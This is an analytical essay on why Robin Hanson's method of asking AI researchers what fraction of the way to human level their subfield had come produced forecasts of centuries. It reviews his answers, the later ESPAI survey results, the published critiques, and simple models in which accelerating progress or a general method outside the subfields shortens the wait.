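# Why asking AI researchers how far their subfield had come failed to predict general-purpose AI

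## What the question asked and how a date was drawn from it

In the fraction-of-distance question, a forecaster asks artificial intelligence (AI) researchers what fraction of the distance from some past starting point to human-level performance their own field has covered. The forecaster then calculates an arrival date by assuming that progress will continue at the same rate. The question comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate*, an August 2012 blog post, and Hanson kept asking researchers until 2017. Most of them said 10 percent or less for the previous twenty years, which placed human-level AI centuries away. Within about a decade, single models trained on very broad collections of data were outperforming specialised systems in several of the fields Hanson had asked about.

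Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames centre. In 2012 he presented a paper at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a meeting of specialists in probability, and the other talks made him think about how far the field had moved in 21 years. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated about 27 percent of its sentences as true of the video and about 8 percent as describing something salient in it. Hanson thought this was a good result for such a hard problem.

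He then asked how far the field had come in two decades, "compared to how far we have to go" before it matches human abilities. For the probability-related areas he knew best, he guessed 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he saw, if anything, a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other people at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed with him. Hanson suspected their figure was typical of AI. If it was, and the field kept to the same pace, there was probably "at least a century to go", and possibly many centuries.

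A year later he added a rule that researchers should judge their field as people understood it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can define the field as whatever went well and report great progress.

### From a fraction to a date

Hanson's wording can be read in two ways. Taken literally, it compares the distance covered with the distance still to go. In his own answer, however, 5 percent meant 5 percent of the whole distance from where the field stood twenty years earlier to human level. For any given percentage, the literal reading makes the remaining time exactly twenty years longer, which hardly matters when the estimate is in centuries.

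The post contains no worked arithmetic. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, later supplied it in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the initials stand for human-level AI). Suppose a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years. At the same average speed the whole journey takes *T/f* years, and *T* of those have already gone by, so

remaining time = *T/f* − *T*.

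If a researcher says the field has come 5 percent of the way in twenty years, then at that rate reaching human level takes 20/0.05 = 400 years in total, of which 380 remain. An answer given in 2012 therefore gives a date of 2392. An answer of 10 percent leaves 180 years and gives a date of 2192. Hanson's estimate of "at least a century" was thus cautious, given his own numbers.

The forecast is very sensitive to small differences at the low end of the scale, where most of the answers fell. Answering 4 percent instead of 5 adds a hundred years, as much as answering 10 percent instead of 20. It is hard to believe that anyone can tell 4 percent of the way to human-level analogical reasoning from 5 percent.

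This gives a date for one field. To get a date for AI as a whole, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when half of the fields have reached human level. The resulting date depends a good deal on that assumption and on the assumption of constant speed.

### Why ask about the past

People had also asked researchers directly, many times, when human-level AI would arrive, and the answers gave much shorter timelines. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, put them at thirty or forty years and pointed out that this fits badly with fields that have moved 5 or 10 percent in twenty years and are not speeding up. Both sets of answers came from people who worked in AI, so a forecaster had to decide which to believe.

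Hanson explained why he believed the fractions in an interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He drew on construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. People asked about something distant and abstract reach for simple theories, feel confident in them and neglect messy details, while people asked about something close see all the difficulties. He compared this to marriage, where people happily predict a good one over a lifetime but are much less sure about next week with the person they are seeing. A question about when AI in general will arrive puts researchers in the distant frame of mind. But a researcher who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years will remember the obstacles nobody has overcome when asked how far the work has got.

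Hanson also distrusted the dates because researchers contradicted themselves. They gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything, though he thought the job losses should follow soon after. Later surveys found the same inconsistency. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median answers were more than 69 years apart. The date question therefore has a serious defect, though the fraction question may have one too.

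Hanson also described his arithmetic as an "outside view" calculation, a term coined by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the case at hand, including its plan, obstacles and progress so far. One who takes the outside view treats the case as a member of a class and asks how the other members turned out. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman traces the distinction to a team he led in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, they had an outline and a couple of chapters. Each member privately guessed how long a full draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about similar teams at the same stage. Fox said that roughly 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had needed between seven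 and ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

Hanson had long applied this lesson to technology. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2005) wondered whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at "how long similar innovations have taken in the past". Grace likewise suggested that one possible explanation for the gap between the surveys is that the date question invites the inside view and the fraction question invites the outside view.

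But the label "outside view" fits Hanson's method only loosely. Kahneman's team reached its two-year guess partly by extrapolating from the chapters it had already written, which Kahneman counts among the mistakes of the inside view. Hanson did much the same with research fields, applying their pace over the first stretch to the rest. (Kahneman's team was far too optimistic, so the method doesn't always err in the same direction.) A strict outside view would need a class of comparable fields that had reached human level, with a record of how long each one took. Hanson had mostly unfinished projects, each with an insider's estimate of its speed. That is still evidence about the past, but it is less useful than Fox's, which came from cases that had ended.

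Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had raised a similar objection on the mailing list in 2005. He argued that no past situation resembled the arrival of AI closely enough, and that a real outside view means finding out "what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it, and that simple linear models often beat expert intuition although the world is not linear. His 2012 calculation is one such model. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* he called disputes over which past cases to use for comparison "reference class tennis". One critic had grouped the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a poor record. Hanson had grouped it with rare jumps in the rate of growth,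 such as farming and industry, and so made a rather different prediction.

In the 2019 interview, Hanson said that the past pace is a guide only while researchers remain in a similar "regime", by which he meant similar problems, tools, people and incentives. Much of the dispute about why the question misled concerns this condition.

### Subfields and general methods

Hanson asked specialists about their own specialities, which made sense given how researchers had organised AI. A subfield is a research area within AI with its own problems and methods, and often its own conferences. Specialists in probability, for example, had created UAI to have a place to publish. When Hanson gave a probability paper at the main international AI conference in 1991, someone in the audience asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. The list in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* shows how finely AI was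 divided. It includes knowledge representation (storing facts in a form a program can reason with), constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that meets many conditions, as in timetabling), analogical reasoning, natural language processing and robotic grasping.

A general method, by contrast, improves many abilities without having been designed for each one. A purpose-built translation system of around 2012 learned from sentences paired with their translations, and improving it did nothing for programs that answered questions or wrote code. A large language model learns to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text covering many languages and subjects, and this training enables it to translate, answer questions and write code.

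Hanson doubted that general methods would matter very much. In the interview he said that most of the value in any toolkit, in industry or education, lies in its many specific tools and rather little in the most general ones, and he expected intelligence to be the same. On this view it makes good sense to survey AI one subfield at a time, since each will have to make its own many small advances, but it makes much less sense if a few general methods are expected to produce most of the progress.

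A decomposed forecast combines separate estimates of the parts of a problem. Hanson's procedure produces one by taking the median of the subfield estimates. Asking directly for the date of HLMI produces a holistic forecast, a single judgement of the whole outcome. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series that has collected forecasts of human-level AI since 2016. In the 2023 round, the median researcher gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047.

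Splitting the question by subfield has an obvious appeal, because each expert speaks only about what they know. A less obvious drawback is that a specialist in grasping reports only on grasping and a specialist in analogy only on analogy, so nobody in the survey is responsible for foreseeing a method from outside that changes both.

### What would count as failure

Nobody can yet say whether the forecast got the date of human-level AI wrong, partly because people disagree about whether it has already happened. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming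 “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of the term has also shifted.

Forecasters still place general-purpose AI decades away when it is strictly defined. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80 percent chance. Hanson gave a later median, roughly 2150, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which dates from when the text generator GPT-3 was in the news. He also offered to bet against it happening in the next thirty years. His original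 fractions imply a still later date, 2192 or 2392.

People still describe progress toward AGI as a fraction. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese news article from September 2026, reports that OpenAI executives say they are 80 percent of the way to AGI and expect to have it internally by the end of the year. If they were counting from the company's founding in December 2015, Hanson's formula would give them nearly three more years, so they evidently expect the last fifth to go faster than the rest.

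The forecast might also be wrong about the subfields' rates of progress, which anyone can now check. At a steady rate, a subfield that had covered 5 percent of the distance in the twenty years to 2012 should reach 8.5 percent by 2026, and one that had covered 10 percent should reach 17 percent. Hanson's rule requires measuring this progress against human level on the problems the subfield's researchers were working on in the early 1990s. If a subfield has instead come close to human level on those problems, the estimated rate was far too low, whatever one thinks about AGI.

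Hanson's post only forecast what would happen "at current rates of progress", and a defender can reply that the rates changed. But Hanson also relied on the forecast to give advice that depended on the rates staying the same. In 2019 he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he argued, partly for that reason, that it was too early to put much effort into the risks.

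## What researchers answered when asked for a fraction

Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson collected about fifteen answers by asking people he met at conferences, workshops and private events. He added each one to his 2012 blog post. The table follows the list AI Impacts compiled from the post, with some details from Hanson's notes.

| Year | Person | Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
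|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | No answer |
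| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | No answer |
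| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Twelve of the fifteen answers are 10 percent or lower, and the median is 5 percent. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, also replied but gave no percentage. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go.

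Specialists in the same or neighbouring fields often disagreed. Cardie put language at 20 percent and Kautz put it at 10, so their implied waits differ by a century. Faltings and Kautz thought programs had matched or beaten people at constraint satisfaction for twenty years, while Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said 10 percent and slowing down. They may have agreed about what the programs could do but had different ideas of what human level means. A computer easily beats a person at fitting a thousand lectures into a timetable, but working out which conditions the timetable ought to meet is a different skill. Meese, who answered 5 percent, studies early visual processing in humans, so that figure may describe how well scientists understand human sight rather than how well machines see.

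Nobody Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration in their subfield's progress. Of the four people who commented on pace in 2015 and 2016, three had noticed acceleration, all within the previous five years. Their fractions were still only 5 or 10 percent. A fraction for twenty years averages a few fast years with a long slow stretch, and Hanson's calculation used only that average.

AI Impacts calculated a median wait of 372 years from 2020 for this sample. That matches a 5 percent answer given in 2012, which implies the 380-year wait calculated earlier (400 − 20), minus the 8 years between 2012 and 2020.

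### The same question in a larger survey

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put a version of Hanson's question to a much larger group in the first ESPAI, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Most of the questions about human-level AI asked for dates or probabilities, but some respondents got the fraction question as a third way to produce a forecast.

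Each of them first named the AI research area they had worked in longest and how many years they had spent there. The survey then described three points:

- A: the state of the area at the start of the respondent's time in it
- B: its state at the time of the survey
- C: the state at which software would have roughly human-level abilities "at the tasks studied in this area"

Respondents gave the fraction of the distance from A to C that the area had covered so far. This wording removes the ambiguity in Hanson's version, but it moves the starting point to the beginning of each person's own career in the area, which might be three years ago or thirty. It also drops Hanson's rule about judging a field as people conceived it twenty years earlier, so a respondent could reasonably take "the tasks studied" to mean the tasks studied today.

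Respondents named their areas in their own words. Human level has a fairly clear meaning in areas that involve things people can do, such as speech recognition and robotics. But optimisation, learning theory and manifold learning are mathematical tools, and it isn't obvious what a respondent would have meant by human level there. The survey reached only machine learning researchers, so two of the fields on Hanson's list, analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, are missing.

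AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers. It applied the same formula to each, replacing Hanson's twenty years with the respondent's own years in the area, and then subtracted four more years to count from 2020.

| Group | Respondents | Median wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ESPAI respondents used | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
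| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| Broad areas, such as "machine learning" | 69 (as stated) | 32 years | 2052 |
| Narrow areas, such as "robotics" | 70 (as stated) | 44 years | 2064 |
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |

The overall figure of 36 years is about a tenth of Hanson's and points to 2056. The direct question about dates, which Hanson distrusted, gave the same year when put to typical authors at machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance within 40 years of 2016. So the fraction question does not produce a forecast of centuries just because it is about the past. The exact match is probably luck, since individual answers varied enormously and four of them implied waits of more than a thousand years.

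People who answered for machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a wait twelve years shorter than people who answered for one part of it. AI Impacts found this odd. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level only when its parts do, the whole should take at least as long as a typical part. One possible reason is that people asked about "deep learning" think first of its successes, whereas roboticists have to consider progress in robotics. At least one of the reported group sizes, 69 and 70, is wrong, because they add up to 139 and AI Impacts used only 107 answers. The 69 may be a copying error, since it is also the size of the group with under ten years' experience. If 70 is right for the narrow group, 37 people gave broad answers. The twelve-year difference is too small to support a strong conclusion anyway.

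AI Impacts left out four people who said their area had already covered at least 100 percent of the distance, because it wanted to know how much progress the unfinished areas still needed. But under its rule that human-level AI arrives when half of the fields get there, a finished field should count as a wait of zero. Leaving such fields out always makes the median later. The effect here is small, since putting the four answers back at the bottom of the ranking moves the median by only two places. It would be larger in a group as small as the eight veterans, if any of the four belonged to it. In Hanson's sample, however, AI Impacts seems to have kept the two answers about constraint satisfaction, judging by the median, which is 372 years with them and 374 without.

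### Why veterans implied longer waits

When Hanson saw these results, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested that AI Impacts filter its sample the same way. Doing so raised the median from 36 years to 142. This accounts for a good part of the difference between the surveys, though 142 is still far below 372 and is based on eight people.

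AI Impacts offered two explanations. The first is that most of the progress was recent. Someone who started in 2011 would then have seen only the fast years, while someone who started in 1991 would be averaging them with two slow decades. Consistent with this, 67 percent of respondents said that progress was faster in the second half of their time in their area than in the first. The second explanation is that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen, perhaps because they haven't yet watched an exciting result turn out to matter less than people hoped.

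The calculation suggests a third possibility, that people asked for a fraction tend to pick a modest number without adjusting it much for the period it covers. A person with five years in an area produces the newcomers' median wait by answering about 15 percent. A person with twenty years produces the veterans' median by answering about 12 percent, and a person with twenty-five years does so by answering almost 15. The whole gap could therefore arise with both groups giving nearly the same percentage, because the same percentage yields a longer wait for a longer career. At a steady pace, the veteran should have seen about four times as much progress as the newcomer. If both say 15 percent, the veteran may not have adjusted for the longer period, but the published medians also fit the first explanation, that very little happened in the veteran's first fifteen years.

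If newcomers were generally more optimistic about AI, they should also have expected HLMI sooner. Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that the number of years since a respondent began a PhD did not predict their date for HLMI, after controlling for region, gender, citations and the form of the question. The 2023 survey found no significant effect of time in the field either. These results count against general optimism among newcomers, although newcomers might still overrate progress in their own area. The results fit the idea that everyone had seen the same recent acceleration, which the formula spread over careers of different lengths.

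Selection may also play a part. Students tend to enter areas that are moving quickly, so people with five years' experience in 2016 would have clustered where recent progress was good. Researchers with twenty years in one area are necessarily in an area that still had enough unsolved problems to occupy them. Neither group gives a fair picture of how fast AI as a whole was moving. Respondents were also less experienced than non-respondents, averaging 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1 for a random sample of people who ignored the invitation. Since experience goes with longer implied waits, the 36-year figure is probably a little short even for authors at those two conferences.

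AI Impacts thought a forecaster in 2016 should prefer the newcomers' shorter waits if the recent pace was going to continue or increase, and the veterans' longer average if the acceleration was temporary. Researchers were asked whether progress had sped up but not whether the faster pace would last, so their answers couldn't help with that choice.

### What the later rounds published

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) still contains the fraction question, with the same three points, in a block headed "HLMI Outside view". The survey received 738 responses. AI Impacts' published results cover dates, risks and research priorities, but not the answers to the fraction question.

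The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds, but again reports no fractions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the fullest account of the round, reports only the companion question about pace. Most respondents again said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

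The two rounds fell on either side of ChatGPT's release, so comparing the fractions would show how much researchers changed their view of how far their subfield had come. AI Impacts released anonymised answers from both rounds, so somebody could still do the calculation, though they would have to allow for respondents' short careers. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area, so for half of the sample the question covered only the period since about 2018.

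### Counting tasks instead of distance

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked what percentage of human tasks AI systems could feasibly do at least as well as a typical human. Human tasks meant all the distinct tasks people do for pay, so a lawyer's job counts as many tasks, and a system might be able to do half of them. The survey had 164 complete responses. The median answer was 21.5 percent for the present, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten.

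Unlike Hanson's fraction, this number includes a task only once AI can do it as well as a typical person, so a system nine tenths of the way there on every task would score zero. A little more progress could then raise the score from zero to nearly 100%. Hanson's fraction would already have been nine tenths, if researchers were able to judge it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked respondents for the future percentages directly, so nobody had to assume a constant rate of progress. The median respondent expected progress to speed up, with AI gaining another 18.5 points in five years after taking its whole history to reach 21.5 percent of tasks. They gave an even chance that AI systems would collectively be able to do 90 percent of tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50.

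The individual answers are much less reassuring than the medians. For each of the three years they ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that they had minimal value for quantitative forecasting. In a separate set of questions, respondents estimated the probability of events expected within about three years, such as the arrival of highly autonomous cars. Of the 157 respondents who counted as experts, 41 answered 0 or 100 percent to at least one of these questions, which is rarely justified for an uncertain event. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI expected each level of automation sooner, and with more certainty, than people at the two more general conferences.

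### The dispute over Hanson's sample

Hanson used his estimate in *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about a future economy run by "ems", software copies of individual human brains. The book assumes that brain emulation will arrive in roughly a century, before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, so its scenario depends on slow progress in other kinds of AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, thought this part of the book was weak. Hanson admits that AI researchers usually expect human-level AI in less than fifty years, but he relies instead on what he learned from "meeting experienced AI experts informally". By Alexander's account, he turns their 5 to 10 percent into a wait of at least 400 years. That figure fits only the 5 percent answers, and it includes the twenty years already gone. Alexander objected that Hanson was ignoring published surveys of hundreds of researchers,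 done with validated techniques, in favour of a handful of conversations. He also accused Hanson of a double standard for rejecting large surveys of AI experts as potentially biased while citing a few enthusiastic futurists for the date of brain emulation. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist about that date.

The second charge seems fair. The first is also fair, since Hanson asked whoever he happened to meet, including some people who had come to hear him speak, and kept no record of how he chose them. But the main large survey available at the time also had a sampling problem. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count 170 responses, with a median date of 2040 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and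 note that more than 40 percent came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence. Those groups gave the earliest dates. Müller and Bostrom also used a less demanding definition than the ESPAI later did, requiring only that a machine do most human professions as well as a typical person.

Peter McCluskey defended Hanson eleven days after Alexander's review, in Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016). McCluskey wrote that Hanson had explained his method as a way to get the experts' outside view, and that psychologists have documented large errors among forecasters who neglect it. Careful sampling guards against a different error. McCluskey went back to the forecasting specialists Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver to see which error mattered more, and decided "that was the wrong question". Neither suggests that better sampling, or a strict preference for the outside view, will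 make someone a good forecaster. They recommend drawing on several approaches, so McCluskey thought people should be glad to have two and should want more.

Grace and colleagues were collecting their answers while this exchange was going on. Their survey combined the two approaches by putting Hanson's question to a systematically drawn sample, and the typical respondent's answer implied far less than four centuries. The survey gave some support to Hanson's narrower point that veterans expect the remaining progress to take longer than others do. A larger survey of veterans from every part of AI could have settled whether 5 percent was their typical answer, but not whether they were right or whether the median of their fields was the right number for a forecaster to use.

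McCluskey also doubted the median. He argued that Hanson's use of it makes sense if AI needs success in many subfields, but much less sense if success in one can make the others obsolete. Some subfields are tasks that an intelligent machine has to manage, such as vision or language, and slow progress in these may well delay AI as a whole. Others are guesses about how to build intelligence. McCluskey expected a few good guesses to make the typical one irrelevant, as neural networks were already doing to genetic algorithms, programs that improve solutions by imitating natural selection. Hanson's list mixes tasks such as grasping and language with approaches such as constraint satisfaction and knowledge representation. His rule of using the field boundaries of twenty years ago was meant to exclude passing fads, but McCluskey noted that some of the changes since then were "increased wisdom",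 which the rule also excludes. He gave Hanson about a 15 percent chance of being basically right about the timing.

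## What the calculation assumes

AI Impacts states two assumptions, that the pace of progress is constant and that the median subfield represents AI as a whole. The calculation also makes three less obvious assumptions: a single number can measure how far a subfield has come, the list of subfields includes everything that matters, and no method from outside the subfields can speed up many of them at once.

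### Which subfields have to finish

McCluskey's doubt about the median, in Bayesian Investor, matters because replacing the median with another rule can move the predicted date by thousands of years. The table applies Hanson's formula to his fifteen answers and counts each wait from the year of the answer.

| Answers that must reach human level | Answer that sets the date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | Constraint satisfaction, already there | None |
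| 3 of 15 | Natural language processing, 20% | 80 years |
| 4 of 15 | Several fields at 10% | 180 years |
| 8 of 15 (the median) | Several fields at 5% | 380 years |
| 12 of 15 | Several fields at 5% | 380 years |
| 13 of 15 | Computer-assisted training or robotic grasping, under 1% | More than 1,980 years |
| 15 of 15 | Explanations people can understand, under 0.5% | More than 3,980 years |

Five people answered 5 percent, so the date is the same whether the rule requires eight answers, twelve, or any number in between. Requiring a thirteenth adds at least 1,600 years. Nobody would accept the first row as the date for human-level AI, since a program that fits lectures into a timetable can't do much else. But it is hard to say why human-level AI should require eight of these answers rather than four or thirteen.

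In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that human-level AI probably needs human-level abilities in most subfields, so it should take even longer than the two to four centuries he expected half of them to take. AI Impacts mentions the opposite possibility, that a few subfields reach human level much earlier than the rest and people count the result as artificial general intelligence. The disagreement is about how abilities depend on one another, and a specialist's report on one subfield contains very little information about that.

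The calculation also depends on which subfields are on the list. Some appear more than once because Hanson happened to meet two people who worked in them, and AI Impacts points out that some subfields important to general AI may not exist yet. A missing subfield could be progressing slowly, which would push the date back, or it could produce a method that all the others adopt. Hanson's list has no entry for neural networks, and his rule of judging fields as people conceived them twenty years earlier would have made a new field hard to add. Even if he had added neural networks, they would have been only one of sixteen entries in the median.

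### Measuring the distance

A researcher who answers "5 percent" needs some scale on which human level is 100 percent. The choice of scale matters even for a single program. The video demonstration that impressed Hanson in 2012 scored more than three times as high when judges counted true sentences as when they counted salient ones.

The choice of measure also changes the forecast. Suppose people make mistakes 5 percent of the time on a test, and in twenty years programs have gone from 50 percent mistakes to 25. In percentage points, the programs have covered 25 of the 45 points to the human level, or 56 percent of the distance, and Hanson's formula predicts that the rest will take 16 years. But an engineer might reasonably count halvings of the error rate instead, because the last few mistakes are usually the hardest to remove. Getting from 50 percent to 5 takes 3.3 halvings, so one halving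 is 30 percent of the distance, and the formula predicts another 46 years.

Progress that is steady on one scale is uneven on the other. The assumption that a field will continue "at the same rate" therefore means nothing until someone chooses a scale. Hanson left that choice to each respondent, so the median combines answers based on whatever scales they had in mind.

Hanson later suggested a milestone that economists can measure, the point when the world spends as much of its income on computers and software as on human minds. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he noted that most income pays for human minds, while the share that pays for computers and software has grown but is still small. A forecaster would compare the distance left with the distance covered in twenty years. If the distance left was five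 times as great, the wait would be a century. Hanson's own attempts had given several centuries.

Income at least has units, but it doesn't measure ability. If programs became very capable and very cheap, they could do a large part of the world's work while accounting for a small part of its income. Companies may also take years to adopt programs that already work.

### If progress speeds up

Hanson's straight line divides the gain of the past twenty years evenly among them. Suppose instead that the amount of progress made each year doubles every five years. Total progress after *t* years is then

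*a* × (2^(*t*/5) − 1) percent,

where *a* is a constant that the researcher's answer fixes. After twenty years the bracket equals 15, so an answer of 5 percent makes *a* one third. The total reaches 100 percent when 2^(*t*/5) equals 301, which happens after about 41 years. Twenty of those have already passed, so 21 remain. The researcher has given the same answer as before, and the wait has fallen from 380 years to 21.

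In this model, the doubling time matters far more than the fraction a researcher reports. An answer of 1 percent implies a wait of 33 years and an answer of 10 percent implies 16, whereas the straight-line calculation put the two forecasts 1,800 years apart. Hanson put most of his effort into collecting fractions, but if progress was accelerating, he would have learned more by asking how quickly it was doing so.

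If AI progress had accelerated enough to explain the failed prediction, the acceleration would have left obvious traces in the past. The table shows what a researcher who answered 5 percent would have seen at different doubling times.

| Yearly progress doubles every | Share of the 20-year gain made in the second decade | Years left after the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 380 |
| 20 years | 59% | 68 |
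| 10 years | 67% | 39 |
| 5 years | 80% | 21 |
| 2.8 years | 92% | 12 |

With a five-year doubling time, the subfield would have gained one point in the first decade and four in the second, with more than half of the total coming in the last five years. Anyone who had worked in it for all twenty years should have noticed the acceleration, yet only four of the nine people who told Hanson about the pace in their field had seen any.

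A researcher could more easily miss yearly progress doubling every twenty years, which puts 59 percent of the gain in the second decade. Such a doubling would still cut the wait from 380 years to 68, so "no noticeable acceleration" is too weak as evidence for a forecast of centuries. But doubling every twenty years doesn't explain how a subfield could go from 5 percent to human level in about a decade. If the acceleration came from the subfield's own work, yearly progress would have had to double about every 2.8 years, and the researchers Hanson asked would have had to overlook that nearly all of their progress was recent.

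### A method from outside the subfield

The acceleration could have come from somewhere else. The following two-part model is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data.

A subfield's own researchers add 0.25 points a year, which gives 5 percent over twenty years. Meanwhile people elsewhere are developing a general method. By the date of the survey, this method has contributed a total of 0.1 point to the subfield, and its contribution doubles every 15 months. After *t* more years the subfield has reached

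5 + 0.25*t* + 0.1 × 2^(*t*/1.25) percent.

The last two columns of the table show the wait Hanson's formula would give if he asked a twenty-year veteran again on that date, and the wait in the model.

| Years after the survey | From the subfield's own work | From the general method | Total | Wait by Hanson's formula | Wait in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | About 370 years | 12.3 years |
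| 5 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 7.9 | About 280 years | 7.3 years |
| 10 | 7.5 | 25.6 | 33.1 | About 44 years | 2.3 years |
| 12.3 | 8.1 | 91.9 | 100 | None | None |

The subfield reaches human level in about 12 years, although the general method accounts for only a fiftieth of its progress at the survey date. No respondent could have noticed that contribution, since nobody can tell 5.1 percent of the way to human level from 5.0. An honest, careful and experienced specialist would have correctly reported 5 percent and no acceleration. Even five years later, a repeat of the survey would have produced an estimate of nearly three centuries to human level.

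Asking more specialists would not have helped. Suppose the same method makes the same contribution to two other subfields, one whose own work covered 20 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years and one whose own work covered 1 percent. Hanson's formula predicts that they will take another 80 and 1,980 years. In the model, they reach human level within eight months of each other. Taking the median of many estimates limits the effect of one specialist's bad judgement, but it can't correct the error here because all the specialists leave out the method's contribution.

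The result depends on the numbers assumed. If the general method's contribution doubles every two years, reaching human level takes about 20 years. If the method starts out a tenth as large, it takes about 16. Neither change brings the result close to Hanson's forecast, but a limit on the method's contribution would. If the method levels off after contributing 20 points, the subfield's own researchers have to cover the other 75 at their old pace, which takes 300 years. A forecaster who accepts the general form of this model therefore still has to decide how far a general method can go before it levels off, and Hanson had reasons to think it would not go very far.

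### Hanson's case for gradual progress

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few big steps. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he explained why lumpiness matters so much to forecasts. If human-level AI will arrive in a single step at a random time, after 200 years on average, the chance is one in 200 every year, including next year, and about 6 percent over the next twelve years. If it instead needs thousands of small advances, some will come early and others late, and the differences will mostly cancel out. The whole process will then take 200 years, give or take perhaps 10 percent, so a much earlier arrival is almost impossible.

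Hanson thought the evidence favoured the view that progress comes mostly from many small advances. He considered citations one of the most concrete measures of how much a research idea matters. In every academic field, most papers get few citations, and the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of the total. Studies of innovation also find mostly small improvements, with an occasional larger one. Hanson recalled a data series tracking the best locomotive in service since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps account for only a small part of the overall improvement. A big idea also usually needs many small ones before it works, so its effects arrive gradually.

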